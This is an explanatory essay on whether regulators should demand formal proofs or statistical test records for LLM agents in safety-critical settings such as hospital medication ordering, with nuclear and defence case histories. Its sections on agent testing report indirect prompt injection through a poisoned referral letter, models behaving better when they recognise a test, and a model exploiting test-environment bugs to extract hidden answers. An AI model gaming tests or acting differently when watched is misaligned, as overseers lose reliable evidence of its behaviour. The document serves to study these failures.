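# The regulatory preference for mathematical certainty about LLM agents in safety-critical use

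## What a formal guarantee is and what an LLM agent is

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the proof covers, provided certain assumptions hold. Computer scientists have written such proofs for ordinary programs since the 1960s. An LLM agent is a newer kind of software in which a large language model (LLM), which generates text piece by piece, works in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools or machines. When companies use agents in safety-critical work, where a failure could cause death, injury or serious damage, somebody has to decide what evidence of safety is good enough. Some regulators, standards bodies and engineers prefer a proof to a good test record. Finding out how far that preference goes requires reading the laws and standards themselves.

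A hypothetical hospital agent reads patient records and places medication orders under one rule: no order may exceed the dose limit for the drug and the patient's weight, or conflict with a recorded allergy. Real systems are close to this. In Utah, patients can renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through Doctronic, an AI service, for $4 each, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). For each group of medicines in the pilot, the company's doctors check 250 requests before any renewal goes out, then another 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests between January and September 2026. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) found doctors wary of the programme. Utah has since approved three more pilots, which could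 eventually let AI provide care plans and medications without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026).

### Who can ask for a proof

Utah runs the Doctronic pilot in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the state waives certain rules so that a company can try out a new technology. Such rules differ in where they come from and how binding they are. A law binds everyone within its scope, and courts can enforce it. A regulator is a public body with legal power to license, approve or stop an activity, and it often has some freedom to decide what evidence it will accept. A technical standard is a document in which a body of experts sets out how to do something, and it becomes binding only when a law, a regulator or a contract makes it a condition. A designer may also prove a property without any outside demand,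 because it seems good engineering.

Some official documents impose no requirements. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards institute NIST only invited comments on how to secure agents. The questions cover controls on the model, controls on the surrounding system, and human oversight. The practices listed do not include formal verification.

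### Tests, statistical bounds and proofs

To check whether its agent ever breaks the dose rule, the hospital can run it on 3,000 past cases. If every order stays within the limit, the hospital knows that the agent followed the rule in those cases, but not that it always will. In his 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare described how programmers usually come to believe that a program will always work after it succeeds on a reasonably wide variety of examples.

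A statistical bound is a more modest claim that testing can justify. If the 3,000 cases are a random sample of those the agent will meet, and none of them fails, the hospital can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. An agent that failed more often would get through 3,000 cases without a failure less than 5% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The bound no longer applies if the hospital opens a children's ward and the mix of patients changes. It also allows for some failures. At 100,000 orders a year, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 means nearly 100 bad orders.

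A proof rules out failure in every case it covers, including cases that nobody thought to test. A standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Its developers say that a proof can establish the absence of bugs, which testing cannot do because it only reveals bugs that are present.

### A three-line program and its proof

A proof needs an exact target. A formal specification is a requirement written in a mathematical language, so that whether a system meets it has an exact answer. Formal verification means proving by mathematics that a system, or a model of it, meets such a specification in every case covered. The hospital might put this program between its agent and the pharmacy:

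```
limit := max_per_kg * weight
dose  := requested
if dose > limit then dose := limit
```

Hoare's notation for a specification is P {Q} R: if P is true before program Q runs, R is true when it finishes. Let W stand for the patient's actual weight in kilograms. The specification is then:

weight = W { the three lines } dose ≤ max_per_kg × W

The proof follows the program line by line. Line one sets the limit to max_per_kg × weight, which by assumption equals max_per_kg × W. Line two sets the dose to whatever the agent requested. Line three cuts the dose to the limit if the request exceeds it; otherwise the dose is already within the limit. In both cases the dose is at most max_per_kg × W. This short proof covers every number the agent could request, which no amount of testing could do.

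The guarantee holds only if the assumption is true. Suppose a nurse enters a 20 kg child's weight in pounds. The field now reads 44, and the program allows more than twice the proper dose. The proof is still valid, but its premise is false. The specification also doesn't require the program to treat anyone, so a program that set every dose to zero would satisfy it. Hoare made the same point about his own example, a routine that divides by repeated subtraction, which he proved formally in twelve lines. He called the property he had proved necessary but not sufficient for correctness. His theorem also covers only runs that finish, so it remains true even though the routine subtracts zero forever when the divisor is zero.

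A proof about a program also depends on assumptions about the system that runs it. Hoare noted that computers differ in what they do when a sum grows too large: one machine stops, another returns the largest number it can hold, and a third wraps round to zero. A proof holds only on a machine that obeys the axioms it used. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists such assumptions for a real system. The proof covers the C code and, on some processors, the binary code. It assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. The developers regard the list as a strength, since a reviewer can examine a few specific assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code. They also concede that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". Every formal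 guarantee is conditional in this way, because the property is proved only under stated assumptions.

For larger systems, engineers use a verifier, a program that looks for a proof or a counterexample. A verifier is sound if it never calls a false property proved, and complete if it settles every case. It could be sound but useless by always answering "unknown", or complete but dangerous by approving everything. Soundness comes first in safety work because a false proof may lead to someone's death, while an unsettled case means more work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of LLM agents and found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable while also preserving the intended meaning of the rules and keeping the agent useful.

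### How an LLM agent works

NIST describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. The scaffolding is ordinary code, and it carries out all of the system's actions. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models.

Suppose a doctor in the hospital types an instruction to start the standard antibiotic for the child in bed 12. The scaffolding sends this text to the model, together with a list of available tools. The model outputs a structured request, made up of a tool name and its arguments, to look up the child's weight. Ordinary code runs the query and adds the result, 20 kg, to the text. The model then processes the whole longer text and requests the allergy list, which comes back empty. It next requests an order for 300 mg,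 the most this child can have of a drug capped at 15 mg per kilogram, and the code places the order. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer and no tool call.

Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, built a test environment of this kind, with 14 tools for actions such as searching real, de-identified patient records and creating medication orders. Its 100 tasks are adapted from actual consultations between doctors and take 27 tool calls on average. An order late in such a run depends on a long chain of earlier results.

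*Soteria* (2026), a proposal for formally verified planning by agents, puts the loop into mathematics. An agent consists of a model, a set of tools, the state of the environment and a set of specifications. Each tool *a* has a contract (Pₐ, Qₐ), a condition on its inputs and a condition relating inputs to outputs, so Hoare's pattern reappears at the level of the single tool call. A run produces a trace, ⟨(a₁, x₁, r₁), …, (aₖ, xₖ, rₖ)⟩, which lists each tool with its arguments and its result. The run conforms if the trace satisfies every specification and every call meets its input condition. In these terms the hospital's rule becomes: for every call order(patient, drug, dose) in the trace,

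dose ≤ max_per_kg(drug) × weight(patient), and drug conflicts with nothing in allergies(patient).

The formula constrains orders and records. The language model does not appear in it.

### What separates an agent from ordinary software

Hoare started from the premise that anyone can, in principle, deduce all the properties of a program from its text. That premise fits the scaffolding well but the model badly, because the model's behaviour comes from its weights, a very large collection of numbers adjusted in training, and the dose rule is not written anywhere in them. The weights are a mathematical object, so proof is still possible in principle, but there is no written logic for it to follow line by line.

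Its outputs also vary. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software normally draws one at random. The outputs can vary even when the software always takes the most likely token. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers used this setting, sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because the server handles requests in batches of changing size, which affects how it rounds its sums. When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic to be independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched, although in a separate speed test the processing time rose from 26 seconds to 42. The variation can therefore be removed, but a perfectly repeatable agent could still be wrong, for example by ordering the same overdose every time.

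The *PhysicianBench* results give an idea of how much this variation matters in practice. The best of 12 models completed 46% of tasks in a single run, but only 28% in all three runs. The second figure would have been about 10% if the model had an independent 46% chance of completing each task in each run, and 46% if it had behaved identically every time. It evidently completed some tasks reliably and others only by chance. These models date from the first half of 2026 and newer ones may do better, but a single run still can't show how consistently a model completes a task.

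Open-ended input is harder to fix. The dose program takes three numbers, while the agent takes whatever the record contains, including free-text notes, pasted letters and typing errors, and nobody can write out the set of all possible notes. Some text may act on the model as an instruction. NIST names this attack, known as indirect prompt injection, among the risks specific to these systems. Even without an attack, small changes in wording or formatting can change how a medical agent uses its tools, according to *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025).

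Finally, the model gets replaced. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives retirement dates for Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that fall one year and fourteen months after the dates in their names. The company promises at least 60 days' notice. A proof about the old weights would not apply to the hospital's replacement model, while a proof about the three-line program would still hold.

### Model, action and outcome

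"Prove that the agent is safe" can mean different things. It could refer to a claim about the model, such as that the network never proposes an order above the limit for any record in a stated set. Proving that claim requires reasoning about the network's weights.

A claim about actions is that every order the software lets through obeys the rule, whatever the model proposes. The three-line program already guarantees this for the dose half of the hospital's rule, because its proof holds for any requested dose. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves a more general theorem, that if the trace complies with the specification and the system returns a tool call, the trace still complies after that call is added. An empty list of orders breaks no dose rule, so applying the theorem to each call in turn shows that the whole run complies. Hoare's rule for loops uses the same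 reasoning, in which a property that holds at the start and is preserved by each pass holds after any number of passes. If the system finds no compliant call within its allotted attempts, it returns an error call that does nothing, so the theorem also holds for a run in which the agent gets nothing done.

Neither claim implies the other. An unreliable model behind a good checker can still produce only permitted orders. Conversely, *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* describes agents that plan correctly and then issue the wrong call or garbled parameters, so even a proof of sound planning would not guarantee a sound order. The checker's guarantee also rests on assumptions. In *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising agents' tool calls, the core functions have proofs written in the proof language Lean, but the behaviour of the tools and the judgement of human reviewers are taken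 on trust. The monitor can confirm that a reviewer approved an action, but not that the approval was correct.

The hospital ultimately wants no patient to be harmed by an order. For that, the weight on file has to be correct, the allergy list complete, and the dose limit medically sound, and the nurse has to give what the order states. If nobody has recorded a patient's penicillin allergy, the agent can order penicillin and still comply fully with its rule.

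Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can close this gap, because the necessary facts become available at different times. In their example, a care robot's plan to visit Room 15 may satisfy every policy even though a clinical procedure has closed the room, which only a check of the ward would reveal. They propose separate checks on the plan, the surroundings and the physical execution, and give each a probability of holding instead of a proof. If each holds with probability at least 0.99, all three hold together with probability at least 0.97. Their argument is structural and has not yet been tested in a trial, and they leave open how to estimate those probabilities from an agent's runs, which are not independent samples. But the point about timing also applies to the hospital,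 where a check made when a dose is ordered can compare it with last night's record but cannot account for kidney failure the next morning.

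## Why rare and severe failures make regulators look beyond testing

The hospital's 3,000 faultless test cases supported a bound of 1 in 1,000 on the agent's failure rate. That might be enough for an agent that orders stationery. If one bad order can kill a child, the hospital will want a far lower bound, and a bound ten times lower requires ten times as many faultless test cases.

### How many trials a small failure rate needs

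Let p be the failure probability the hospital wants to stay below, and 1 − α the confidence it wants to have. An agent whose true failure rate is p or more gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital can rule out such an agent once this probability is no larger than α:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which means n ≥ ln(1/α) / (−ln(1 − p))

Since −ln(1 − p) is always slightly larger than p, a simpler condition is enough:

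n ≥ ln(1/α) / p

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(20) is about 3, so the hospital needs about 3/p trials. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, or less than four months of orders at 100,000 a year. A rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million runs, or thirty years of orders. The same formula applies to hours of operation. Aviation's target for the most dangerous failures is one in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating it would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 342,000 years for a single copy running continuously.

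Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the required runs only moderately, from 30,000 to 46,000. One failure during the test has a similar effect, because the hospital then needs about 47,000 runs to support the same bound at 95% confidence. If the developer repairs the agent after the failure, the hospital has a new agent and must start the count again from zero. In Utah's prescription pilot, doctors check 1,250 requests for each group of medicines. By the same formula, those checks would support a bound of about 1 in 400, and only if the agent got every request right.

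Someone also has to check whether each result is correct. A pharmacist who spends one minute per order would need 50,000 hours to check 3 million orders, or nearly thirty years of full-time work.

### The arguments of 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center set out the problem for flight computers and similar systems. Software does not wear out, they noted, so its faults are there from the start. But its inputs arrive more or less at random, so its failures do too, and statistics can therefore be applied to them. Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy until it first failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies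 side by side would still take 114 years.

Even by Butler and Finelli's own figures, testing takes far less time for systems that receive few inputs. Expected test time is roughly RKt/P, where R is the time one test takes, K the number of inputs per hour in real use, t the length of the mission and P the permitted failure probability. If a test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs a second needs more than a million years of testing, but a system with one input a day needs only 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli excluded such slow systems because they are not real-time systems. The hospital agent is much closer to them than to a flight computer. It handles about 11 orders an hour, and the hospital can test many copies at once on old records. The million-year figure therefore doesn't apply to it. The hard part of testing it is finding millions of realistic cases and judging the answers.

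Butler and Finelli examined two ways engineers had hoped to avoid long tests. One was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the ten-hour target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

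The other was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two versions fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson had tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programs in the experiment were fairly unreliable, and nobody can run the experiment on very reliable ones. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures happen once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably not turn up a single joint failure, so the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent and estimate a joint failure rate about a thousand times too low.

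Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding target or give up measuring reliability by experiment, and wrote that "neither option is very appealing." They did not conclude that formal verification solves the problem. No experiment could compare it with voting programs at such low failure rates, so engineers have to choose between the two by extrapolating or by reasoning without experiments.

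Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993, by asking what a rational observer should believe after a long run without failures. Suppose the observer starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds on the next thousand, but very little confidence in the next billion. To be confident of a billion hours after a feasible test, the observer must have been nearly confident of it beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice and models of a system's structure. They thought that combining this evidence with tests helps, but not enough, and they saw no way at the time to validate such extreme targets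 for complex software.

Many systems have less demanding reliability targets. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He concludes that standards are therefore unlikely to make quantification an explicit objective, and that a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. The hospital's 30,000 runs are quite feasible, and it would make little sense to skip them just because flight computers need billions of hours of testing.

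For the extreme targets, developers make up for the limits of testing mostly by understanding the system. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that testing alone is insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks. For higher stakes, developers need a near-complete account of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design removes them, written as a structured argument that a regulator can assess. A formal proof can be part of that account. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible at present for machine learning, whose inner workings are opaque, and they call proposals for AI with built-in guarantees speculative. Engineers who find testing insufficient will therefore also struggle to get the understanding they want instead, at least for the model itself.

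### Why agents are harder to test

The 3/p rule assumes independent trials, test cases that resemble real ones, and a system that stays the same. All three assumptions are doubtful for an LLM agent.

Any action in an agent's run can go wrong. If each action fails with probability 1 in 10,000, independently of the others, a run of 200 actions contains at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. To keep that probability below 1 in 10,000, each action would have to fail less than about once in 2 million. The risk is lower if errors cluster in the same few runs. The calculation also assumes a constant error rate, but one misread weight early in a run can spoil every order after it. Bensalem and colleagues stress that an agent's errors pass from text into tool calls and then into outside systems. They argue that nobody can list every possible failure at design time, so testing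 alone can't provide the assurance that safety-critical use requires.

The inputs also change after release, for instance when the hospital adopts a new template for its notes. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which minor changes to a prompt's form made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20%. A good score on one phrasing is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to another.

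Attackers are a different problem because they don't pick inputs at random. Suppose one referral letter in 10 million contains wording that makes the agent ignore the allergy list. In 30,000 random tests, the hospital has a 0.3% chance of finding one. An attacker who discovers the wording can put it in every letter. The failure rate on ordinary traffic was accurate, but it doesn't measure this risk. Bensalem and colleagues cite attack success rates above 84% on a 2024 benchmark. Current models may resist those attacks better, but random tests could still miss wording that an attacker would exploit. Levy and Perl's proposed testing method excludes deliberate attacks.

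Copies of one model share its faults. If 500 hospitals use the same agent and it misreads a new drug label, all 500 may place the same wrong order on the same morning. The average number of bad orders might be no higher than with 500 different systems, but a regulator has more reason to worry about the simultaneous errors than about the average. Shared faults also weaken a popular safeguard, in which a second model reviews the first one's orders. If each misses 1 error in 100, together they miss 1 in 10,000 only if their misses are independent. If they always miss the same errors, the second model adds nothing. Knight and Leveson found shared failures even among programs written by separate teams, so two copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently.

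Finally, updating a model can invalidate its test record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, came out on 3 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. The hospital would place about 21,000 orders in those eleven weeks. If it adopted each new model on release, it would switch again before collecting the 30,000 live orders that a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires.

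Changes between versions can also be hard to foresee. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests with requests about evading biosecurity screening. With the external filters switched off, earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused these requests, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did, so the earlier models' record was a poor guide to the new model's behavior. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused throughout, so the external filters would have stopped these requests anyway.

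### When the model recognises the test

A test record is only useful if the agent behaves in tests as it does in use. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that researchers were testing it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and newer models show more of it. According to the news site Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports still more signs.

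Recognising a test does harm only if it changes how the model behaves, and there is less evidence on whether it does. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, meaning that readings of its internal activity linked the awareness to a concrete choice. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 36%. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. The model could therefore have become more careful, less careful or neither.

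*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting but forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with an extra line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. If the effect is general, though, a test that the model can recognise may understate the rate of misconduct in use by a factor of about five.

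How much the hospital's bound weakens depends on when the model recognises a test. Suppose it does so in 40% of test runs, at random, and always behaves well in those. Then only 18,000 of the 30,000 clean runs are informative, and the bound weakens from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6,000, which the hospital could accept. But if the model recognises tests mainly in the situations where it would otherwise misbehave, the clean runs may provide almost no evidence about those situations, and more runs of the same kind won't help. OpenAI added a similar caution to the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication, stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

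A model can also pass a test without doing the task. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The final measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs.

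None of this affects the proof of the three-line dose program, which holds whether or not the model has recognised a test.

### Why an institution might like proof

METR's difficulty was partly a matter of judgement, which is awkward for a regulator to rely on. An official reading a test record has to decide whether the cases were representative, which failures should count and whether the developer left out any bad runs. Independent testers only partly solve this problem. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its published summary.

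A computer can check a formal proof and either accept or reject it. Finding the proof may take years, but anyone who has the program, the specification and the proof can repeat the check without trusting the developer. Repeating 30,000 agent runs is much harder, because an outsider needs the same model, the same tools and realistic patient records, and may still get different outputs.

Proof can also make it clearer who is responsible for a failure, because its assumptions are written down. If a child receives an overdose because a nurse entered the weight in pounds instead of kilograms, the list shows which assumption was violated, and the hospital can't blame the dose program. A test record has no such list, so after an accident the developer can always say that the case was unusual.

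Levy and Perl want most of these advantages from a statistical procedure instead of a proof. They complain that major AI laws and frameworks never specify a numerical level of acceptable risk, and they cite the legal scholar Ebers, who says that companies under the EU's AI Act largely certify themselves. In their scheme, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs, and a standard sampling method is then used to calculate whether the system's failure probability stays below that limit. The result is pass or fail, as with a proof, and a repeat test can overturn it. They argue that setting the threshold publicly also shifts responsibility towards developers in civil liability. The regulator benefits from having a fixed requirement and a repeatable check, and a proof is one way to get both.

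A proof also depends partly on the applicant's judgement, because the applicant often writes the specification and chooses the assumptions. An official who can recheck every line of the proof may still overlook that the specification doesn't limit how often the agent can repeat an order.

### Failures that a proof does not prevent

Proof may also address the wrong failures. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions between components that all work as required. They classify the Chernobyl accident and the crashes linked to the Boeing 737's MCAS flight-control software as failures of this type, or of a mixed type in which a component fault escalates. They also cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied a broad hazard analysis to a machine-learning system for monitoring prescription drugs and found previously unrecognised hazards in its human and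 organisational setting.

The value of a proof depends on where the harm comes from. Suppose 3 in 10,000 medication orders harm a patient, one because the agent exceeds the dose limit and two because the recorded weight or allergy list is wrong. A proof that the agent never exceeds the dose limit would prevent a third of the harm. Weighing every patient on admission might prevent more harm for less money.

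A second objection is that nobody has proved a doctor or a pilot correct. Society accepts both based on examinations, supervised practice and past work, and tolerates some mistakes. If the hospital's doctors exceed the dose limit in 1 order in 1,000, the 3,000 cases without a violation are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the agent does so less often. Demanding a proof about the whole agent could then keep a safer system out of use, and the delay would harm patients. Testing requires a huge number of trials only when the target failure rate is far below what people achieve.

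This argument is good where failures are isolated and the aim is to do better than a person. It is weaker for agents because hundreds of copies can make the same mistake on the same morning, which hundreds of doctors would not do, and because an agent tested in September may have been replaced by a different one by November. Comparing average error rates doesn't account for either difference, or for the attacker with the poisoned letter. The effort a proof requires also matters. Proving the whole agent safe may be out of reach, but the dose limit needs only three lines of code and a proof that fits in a paragraph, and the hospital has no reason to leave that proof out just because doctors work without one.

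## How safety standards link severity to formal methods

At least two public authorities have required mathematical verification before conventional software could be used. Canada's nuclear regulator required it around 1990 for the computers that shut down the reactors at the Darlington power station near Toronto. The UK Ministry of Defence did the same in 1991 for safety-critical software in military equipment. Most industries today use less strict standards, which assign a grade based on the severity of a possible accident. The grade determines which techniques a developer should either use or justify omitting.

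### The Darlington licence

Each Darlington reactor has two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a liquid poison. Ontario Hydro, the station's operator, and AECL, the company that developed the systems, put the decision logic of both into software, which no Canadian nuclear plant had done before. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) interviewed the people involved for *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*. In 1982 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had no objection in principle to using software. By 1987 its staff could not tell from the documents whether the code implemented the requirements, and they hired the computer scientist David Parnas. He advised Ontario Hydro to restructure and rewrite the software. The company refused, because the code had a good record and a rewrite could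 introduce new errors. In January 1989 Parnas proposed that Ontario Hydro instead show, by a systematic comparison, that the code did everything in its specification and nothing else.

The regulator originally wanted software that its staff could review, but it accepted a mathematical comparison because the company would not rewrite the code. An Ontario Hydro engineer told Craigen and colleagues that the company chose formal methods as an alternative to redesign. Parnas disagreed, saying that he had recommended both and that a redesign would have made the formal work cheaper.

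Extreme reliability targets do not explain the demand either. Each shutdown system was allowed to be unavailable for up to a thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year. About 3,000 realistic trials without a failure would support the same figure for software failures on demand, and Ontario Hydro did run random tests. But the regulator believed that the developers had not followed their own quality plan and that the code was more complex than necessary, and good test results would not have settled either complaint.

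Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe how the comparison worked. One team rewrote the requirements as mathematical tables. Another team, working from the code, wrote a table for each subprogram that gave its outputs purely in terms of its inputs. A third group compared the two sets, and analysed every mathematical difference to see whether it changed the behaviour. For the hospital's dose program, the table would be:

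| If | requested ≤ max_per_kg × weight | requested > max_per_kg × weight |
|---|---|---|
| then dose = | requested | max_per_kg × weight |

The table omits the program's intermediate variable, `limit`, so a reviewer can compare the table directly with the hospital's rule. Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, say that in a proper table no two columns can apply at once and one column must always apply. If someone had typed < instead of ≤ in the first column, an order for exactly the maximum dose, such as the 300 mg order for the 20 kg child, would fall into neither column.

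The work took about 35 person-years, almost all of it by hand, with a spreadsheet program to lay out the tables. The specifications, code and proofs for each shutdown system filled 25 three-inch binders, though the rod system had only about 2,500 executable lines. Verification cost about C$4 million of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers. The delay to the licence probably cost far more. Craigen and colleagues estimated that it lasted at least two or three months, and perhaps a year, with interest payments of C$20 million a month. Parnas pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings were also holding up the station.

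Kelly, who worked on the verification for Ontario Hydro, recalls higher costs in *Parnas Tables*, giving over $18 million in one place and "upwards of 30M$" in another. The lower figure seems to come from multiplying 60 people by 60 hours a week, 52 weeks and $100 an hour. The survey's figures are more consistent with each other, since C$4 million for 35 person-years is about C$114,000 per person-year.

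Accounts of the benefit also differ. According to Parnas, the review found a major error, caused by an ambiguous document, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Ontario Hydro and AECL said that nobody had discovered a safety-related problem and that they had needed formal methods only to get the licence. Craigen and colleagues conclude that the work uncovered discrepancies and that the engineers changed the code in a few cases where safety was at issue. Kelly thinks the money bought no increase in safety, and complains that the process did not cover the operating kernel, the compiler or the timing. Nancy Leveson, a consultant to Ontario Hydro, used a different method, fault tree analysis, to trace possible accidents back through the code. It revealed no error that could cause a hazard, but led to 42 changes.

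The regulator issued the full-power licence in February 1990. It called the software "acceptable for the present" but unsuitable in the longer term, and told Ontario Hydro to redesign it. According to Wassyng and colleagues, the licence allowed no changes to the software in the meantime, because the regulator could not have judged a change without repeating the whole exercise.

For the redesign, the companies built verification in from the start. Their new standard required developers to document the software's behaviour as mathematical functions. Engineers proved about 70% of more than 200 design blocks with an automated theorem prover and argued the rest by hand. They could rerun the machine proofs overnight after any change, but they also repeated all of them manually in case the tool had made an error. The companies had first used mathematical checks to get out of a licensing dispute,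 but Lawford and Wassyng say that the regulator did not force them to write mathematical requirements this time. It agreed to the process in advance and then audited samples that the developers could not predict.

### Defence Standard 00-55

The UK Ministry of Defence started with a written rule. In April 1989 a minister told Parliament that consultation would settle how far formal methods would be mandatory (Hansard, 1989). The draft standard came out later that year and caused a dispute among software engineers. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* attributes the dispute mainly to the integral role the standard gave formal methods. The ministry kept the requirement in the interim standard of April 1991. Bradley (1993) noted in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55* that the standard mandated formal methods across a large and influential industry.

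The 1991 rules required developers to write a formal specification and a formal design, and to give formal arguments linking the specification to the design and the design to the code. Suppliers objected that this was unrealistic with the technology of the time. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, describes what is believed to be the first project completed under the rules. The system, SHOLIS, warns a ship's crew when wind or other conditions are outside the limits for a helicopter to take off or land. Every author except King worked for Praxis Critical Systems, which wrote the software and sold the proof tools.

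The engineers specified SHOLIS in Z, a notation built on set theory, and wrote about 150 proofs that the specification was consistent and had the required safety properties. They programmed it in SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada. SPARK's tools turn code and its specification into verification conditions, logical formulas that together imply that the code is correct. SHOLIS produced about 9,000 of them, and the software proved about three quarters automatically. The whole project took 19 person-years. *Fault Breakdown*, a page of teaching material, lists the share of faults and effort in each phase. Dividing one by the other gives a rough measure of how efficiently each kind of check found faults:

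| Check | Faults found (%) | Effort (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the specification | 16 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| System validation test | 21.5 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| Integration test | 1.25 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Proof of the code | 5.25 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Acceptance test | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Unit test | 15.75 | 25 | 0.6 |

Proving the specification took less than half a person-year and exposed 50 faults, even though two teams had already reviewed the document. Eleven faults were operations that contradicted themselves or a general rule of the system, and seven were missing cases. The engineer found some others by noticing, while working out the proof, that the specification described the wrong behaviour, which the logic itself did not reveal. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from very careful reading.

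The comparison with testing has limits. King and colleagues had not analysed how serious the faults were, and the phases ran one after another, so later phases were mostly limited to faults that earlier ones had missed. Proof of the code came late, yet it revealed a sequence of button presses that put the system into an invalid state. Unit tests found errors in two critical calculations where the proof tools could not handle rounding precisely. The engineers proved full agreement with the specification only for the most critical parts of the code, though they checked all of it for run-time errors such as division by zero. An independent team within Praxis reviewed samples of the specification proofs, but the customer reviewed none of the proofs.

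SHOLIS showed that a supplier could meet the 1991 demands, at least on a program with about 27,000 declarations and statements. Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK* also describes a project whose developers used a design tool to generate code for a highly critical control system, planning to convert it to SPARK after testing. Integration stalled when the code turned out to break SPARK's rules. As at Darlington, adding the mathematics afterwards was much harder than designing for it.

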